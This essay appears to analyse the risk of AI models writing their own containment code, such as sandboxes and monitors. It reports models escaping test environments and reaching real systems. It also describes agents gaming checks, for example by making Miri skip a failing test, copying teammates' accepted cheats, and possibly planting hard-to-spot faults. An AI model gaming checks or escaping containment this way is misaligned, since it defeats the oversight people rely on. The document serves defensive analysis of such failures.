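In July 2026, OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Later that month, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described a failure caused by a misunderstanding with a contractor rather than a flaw in the containment code. Its models were supposed to attack imaginary companies on a closed network, but the machines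 had internet access. In six of 141,006 test runs, models got into the systems of three real organisations.

The earliest of these incidents was in April, but Anthropic found them only when it reviewed old records in July. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything either. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The invariant was that the test machines could not reach the internet. The models' prompt included this claim, but nobody had tested it.

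## Estimating the risk when models write containment software

People wrote most of the faulty sandboxes, verifiers and filters that researchers have found so far, but at some AI companies they no longer write most of the code. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 stock-market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a single line or a whole set of changes (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). *Anthropic admite* (iMasters, 2026) gives a clearer figure for May 2026, reporting that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production code base, up from single digits in early 2025.

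No AI company appears to have published how much of its containment code models write, how many unsafe operations that code contains, or who reviews it. Anthropic's filing lists writing code, reviewing code and carrying out safety audits among Claude's tasks, but does not mention sandboxes or monitors. The share of a company's overall code that models write does not show how much of its containment code they write. If containment code made up 1% of a company's contributions, people could write all of it and the company could still report that models wrote 99% of its code.

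The filing also reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading a colleague's changes in 2024 would now need more than 45 hours to read one day's changes as carefully. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), so people still direct most of the work, but they can't be reading every line.

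### How many faults to expect

Suppose a program has n places where a mistake would break a safety guarantee, and each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Then

P(at least one fault) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 4,000 places, roughly the number of unsafe blocks that Bun's audit expected to keep, this gives:

| Chance of a fault at each place | Expected number of faults | Chance of at least one |
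|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 | 4% |

The best available evidence puts unreviewed code near the top of the table or above it. In the agent-written bindings to libgit2 and FFmpeg, reviewers found about one soundness bug per 600 lines of unsafe code. If each place is one such line, 4,000 places would contain about seven faults. Reaching the bottom row would mean removing 99.4% of them. The average AI audit of git2-rs found at most 29% of defects. An audit with that detection rate would have to be run 15 times, assuming each run misses defects at random, but similar audits tend to miss the same ones.

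The count of 4,000 is also too low for a program of this kind, because even safe functions such as `grow` can break an invariant. Every later change can also introduce a fault. If models make ten changes to boundary code each working day, or about 2,500 a year, and 1 in 1,000 introduces a fault, the chance of at least one new fault within a year is 92%.

A fault allows an escape only if it is found and reached. An ordinary program may never reach it, but an AI agent confined by the code can try many inputs and may be able to read the source.

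The formula's assumption of independence is doubtful, because models imitate the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested agents on 96 tasks that required adding an application to an existing repository, and on 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. In both settings, agents wrote vulnerable code more often when the existing code was insecure. Telling them to be careful about security weakened the effect but did not remove it.

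Copying can make a program less likely to contain any fault, even if the expected number of faults stays the same. If the four expected faults in the top row always came in groups of 40, all copied from one bad example, the expected number of groups would be 0.1 and the chance of any fault would fall from 98% to about 10%. But a program with one fault would have 40, and an attacker would have 40 places to try. After confirming one bug, a defender would also know what to search for in the rest of the code.

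### Two layers with the same mistake

Companies can accept some faults in a sandbox if a second layer catches what gets through. If each layer fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If the same cause makes both fail, the figure can be as high as 5%. The general formula for two layers that each fail with probability p is

P(both fail) = p² + φ · p(1 − p)

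where φ is the correlation between their failures, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint failure rate from 0.25% to 0.7%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 2.6%.

A shared cause can be as simple as a repeated mistake. A model that writes a virtual-machine monitor with the overflow-prone test a + n ≤ M may well use the same test in a second program that inspects the guest's requests, and a request that gets past one would then get past the other.

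Engineers have long hoped to make software failures independent by having separate teams write versions of a program and combining the outputs by vote. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programmers from two universities, who each wrote the decision logic for a fictional missile interceptor. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

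*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, writing in Python, Rust and Pascal. The 48 versions that passed an initial test were run on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Only 21 versions ever failed. In 121 (58%) of the 210 pairs they form, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs, so φ was 1. Using different agents helped only a little, lowering the share of exact matches from 65% for pairs from the same agent to 55%.

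Most of the failing versions contained the same geometrical mistake. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle enclosing them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has radius 5, but the circle through all three has radius 13. With a limit of 6, the points fit, but the faulty versions report that they don't. The mistake is easy to make and to overlook because the formula for the circle through three points is standard and gives the right answer for many triangles.

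Majority voting still helped, with the average version failing on 387 inputs and the average group of three on 131. It corrected mistakes that only one version in a group made, but the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs because at least two members shared the geometrical mistake.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss more directly, on 224 programming problems and 12 models. Majority votes among five versions raised the share of fully correct programs from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain possible if the versions had failed independently. When one model wrote all the versions, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

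Better models may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of over 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The models are old and the questions were not about code, but the trend is worrying for anyone who plans to combine the best model from each company. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judge other models' answers, judges from different companies are about as correlated as judges from the same company.

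### One model as author and reviewer

A model's score on a general review test can be a poor guide to how well it reviews its own code. A model corrects the mistakes it recognises as it writes, so those left in the finished code are disproportionately ones it does not recognise, and a second instance of the same model has the same blind spots. A model that catches 95% of planted faults might therefore catch far fewer of its own. This moves the combined failure rate of author and reviewer away from the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent and towards the 5% expected if they shared a cause.

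Experiments on small programs partly support this. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote solutions to 116 contest problems, and a reviewer then returned either the original or a corrected version without running the code.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
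| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude repaired three of its own programs and broke three others. GPT-5.5 gained from reviewing its own work, so self-review can help. A different reviewer isn't always better, since GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's programs and broke 13. Part of the harm comes from letting the reviewer rewrite the code. If a reviewer has to supply a reproducer, as those that checked the bindings did, a wrong suspicion can waste time but can't break a correct program.

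A fresh session is a weaker remedy than it first seemed. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a model catches more errors when it can't see the conversation in which it wrote the work. A later paper by the same researcher, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), excluded one run of uncertain origin, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant. The later paper also planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may come from the outside model's ability rather than its difference from Claude. Planted errors also can't reveal the effect described above, because they aren't mistakes that the model that wrote the work failed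 to recognise.

Vulnerabilities in whole scripts also overlap across models. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), three models received the same prompts for automation scripts, and only three vulnerabilities were unique to one model. None of these experiments tested unsafe Rust or containment code, so φ for a sandbox and its monitor is unknown. A team that plans on 0.25% is assuming that φ is zero, which no measurement supports.

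### Code that passes the check but not its purpose

Besides making honest mistakes, a model may find a way to pass a check without doing what the check is for, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if Miri rejected a test in a hypothetical sandbox, the model could add a line that makes Miri skip the test instead of repairing the unsafe code. Developers add such lines for good reasons when a test calls C code, and Miri could run only 27% of the tests for the agent-written bindings, so one more skipped test would hardly stand out.

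Even rare cheating adds up over a large project. If an agent cheated on 1% of its tasks, it would have a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

Rates measured on single agents can be misleading for teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the faulty test.

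Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone and 33% cheated in the first round of working in teams, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68. An instruction to merge any code that passes Miri might have the same effect.

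Once agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the rejected code still cheated. Agents may treat the record of a cheat as permission, or they may simply learn from it a method that works. Either way, a reviewer that rejects a bad change to a sandbox should also hide it from other agents.

Some other measures worked well. When a team had one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, and to two after a second warning. Cheating also largely stopped when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another experiment in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied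 cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model's ranking in one test may not hold in another.

A model could also insert a fault deliberately and choose one that reviewers were unlikely to notice, so average error rates would be a poor guide to this risk.

### Who should write the unchecked code

*What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (Matsakis, 2026) argues for having agents write in Rust. Matsakis is one of the language's designers and admits that he would be expected to think so. He argues that tests are even less adequate for agents than for people, because an agent's program can pass several sensible tests and then fail in a way he could not have imagined. Rust's type system rules out many such failures before the program runs, though he adds that types can't establish that a program does the right thing. Agents are already writing a lot of Rust. He quotes David Tolnay, a Meta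 engineer, as saying that by October 2026 the company's engineers had written twice as much Rust that year as in the previous nine years combined.

The argument is convincing for safe code, which is most code. It is weakest inside the encapsulation boundary, where the compiler accepts `grow` and anything else with the right types. A language that makes agents productive also tends to increase the amount of boundary code that somebody has to check.

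The strictest response is to bar models from writing unsafe code. Intel's C-to-Rust translator does this and relies on what Intel calls Rust's "Golden Rule", that a function's signature contains everything needed for memory safety, so a model can translate one function at a time without reading the whole program. Unsafe code lacks this guarantee. In `Buffer`, for example, no signature includes the requirement that the length must not exceed the capacity, so a model given only `grow` and the signatures around it cannot detect that the function is wrong.

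But under such a ban, people would have to write the unsafe code, and they make mistakes too. Specialists built most of the eBPF verifier, in which Claude found over 100 soundness bugs, and the agent-written libgit2 binding had fewer known defects than part of its human-written rival. A ban makes sense for ordinary modules, where it has few drawbacks. For the boundary, the evidence supports strict checks on all code, whoever wrote it, more than it supports excluding models.

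Others hold that AI rewrites of C reduce risk overall, which is the reasoning behind Google's work on giflib. In C, a mistake in almost any line can corrupt memory. If a Rust version is the same length and only a tenth of its lines can corrupt memory, it will have fewer memory faults as long as those lines have less than ten times the fault rate of the old C. That margin is generous, though the C code has had many bugs fixed over years of use and the rewrite has not. The case is strongest for libraries that decode untrusted files, such as those a monitor needs to open an agent's images or archives. It is weaker where small differences in behaviour matter, as Ubuntu found with the Rust version of `cp`. It doesn't apply to a new sandbox, because there is no existing code to replace.

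Keller's *Why Rust solves a Problem we no longer have* rejects the focus on languages. It argues that people should state what must never happen and machines should prove that it can't, which makes the code an implementation detail. This would suit a small sandbox with a short specification. But a model can fully satisfy a bad specification, and writing a good one for a large monitor is much of the work.

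### Costs and gaps of the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| ban unsafe code in model-written modules | some speed; people must write the rest | unsafe code in libraries, compiler holes, wrong rules |
| make the boundary smaller | redesign, sometimes slower code | faults in what remains |
| write down invariants | a few lines per type | invariants that are wrong or out of date |
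| use separate reviewers | a few dollars to tens of dollars per audit | mistakes that author and reviewer share |
| require proofs | a precise specification, and a new proof when the code changes | whatever the specification leaves out |
| add a layer in hardware | speed and complexity | actions that the rules allow but should not |

Unlike review, shrinking the boundary removes faults without anyone having to find them. If each place has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault, cutting 4,000 places to 400 lowers the chance of at least one fault from 98% to 33%. It also gives reviewers ten times as long for each place. The remaining places may be the hardest and have a higher error rate, which would make the real improvement smaller.

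A ban on the `unsafe` keyword can be extended to containers that use it internally, but the ban quickly becomes more restrictive. Tiffany and colleagues considered this for RedLeaf, whose isolation fails if one part of the kernel can change data through a read-only reference. Keeping every container that allows such changes out of shared memory would close the gap, but developers could then no longer share ordinary structures such as ring buffers, even in programs that never use the dangerous feature. The team prefers tools that check for the particular operation.

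Written invariants take the least effort of any item in the table and make two of the others work better. In Anthropic's test on known bugs, reviewing agents found nearly twice as many bugs when they had the relevant invariant. A proof also needs the invariant. The person who directs the work should state it, or at least approve it, in case the model has misunderstood the design.

Proofs used to take too much work for most teams. *Static Analysis*, a set of reading notes on verification research, reports that case studies of the Rust verifier Verus needed 31,000 lines of proof for 6,100 lines of code, about five to one. Models can now write much of the proof. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues) tested agents on 849 proof tasks from eight systems that people had already verified with Verus. Those systems came with finished specifications, which a new sandbox lacks. A team can get most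 of the benefit by proving a few small functions that everything else depends on, such as the one that checks an address against a limit. Since Verus ignores Rust's aliasing rules, the team should also run those functions in Miri.

A hardware layer, such as a separate process or virtual machine, brings back some of the overhead of older forms of isolation, which systems such as RedLeaf rely on Rust's types partly to avoid. But it is the remedy least likely to fail in the same cases as the Rust code. The processor blocks a write to forbidden memory whether the cause is a wrong length, a compiler bug or a mistake the reviewer missed.

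Software still has to configure which memory the processor blocks. If one model writes both the sandbox and that configuration, both could again fail for the same reason, so a different author should write the configuration and keep it short. The configuration is also easy to test: a program inside the sandbox can try to write outside its memory or connect to the internet, and the attempt should fail even when the team has switched off the software checks.
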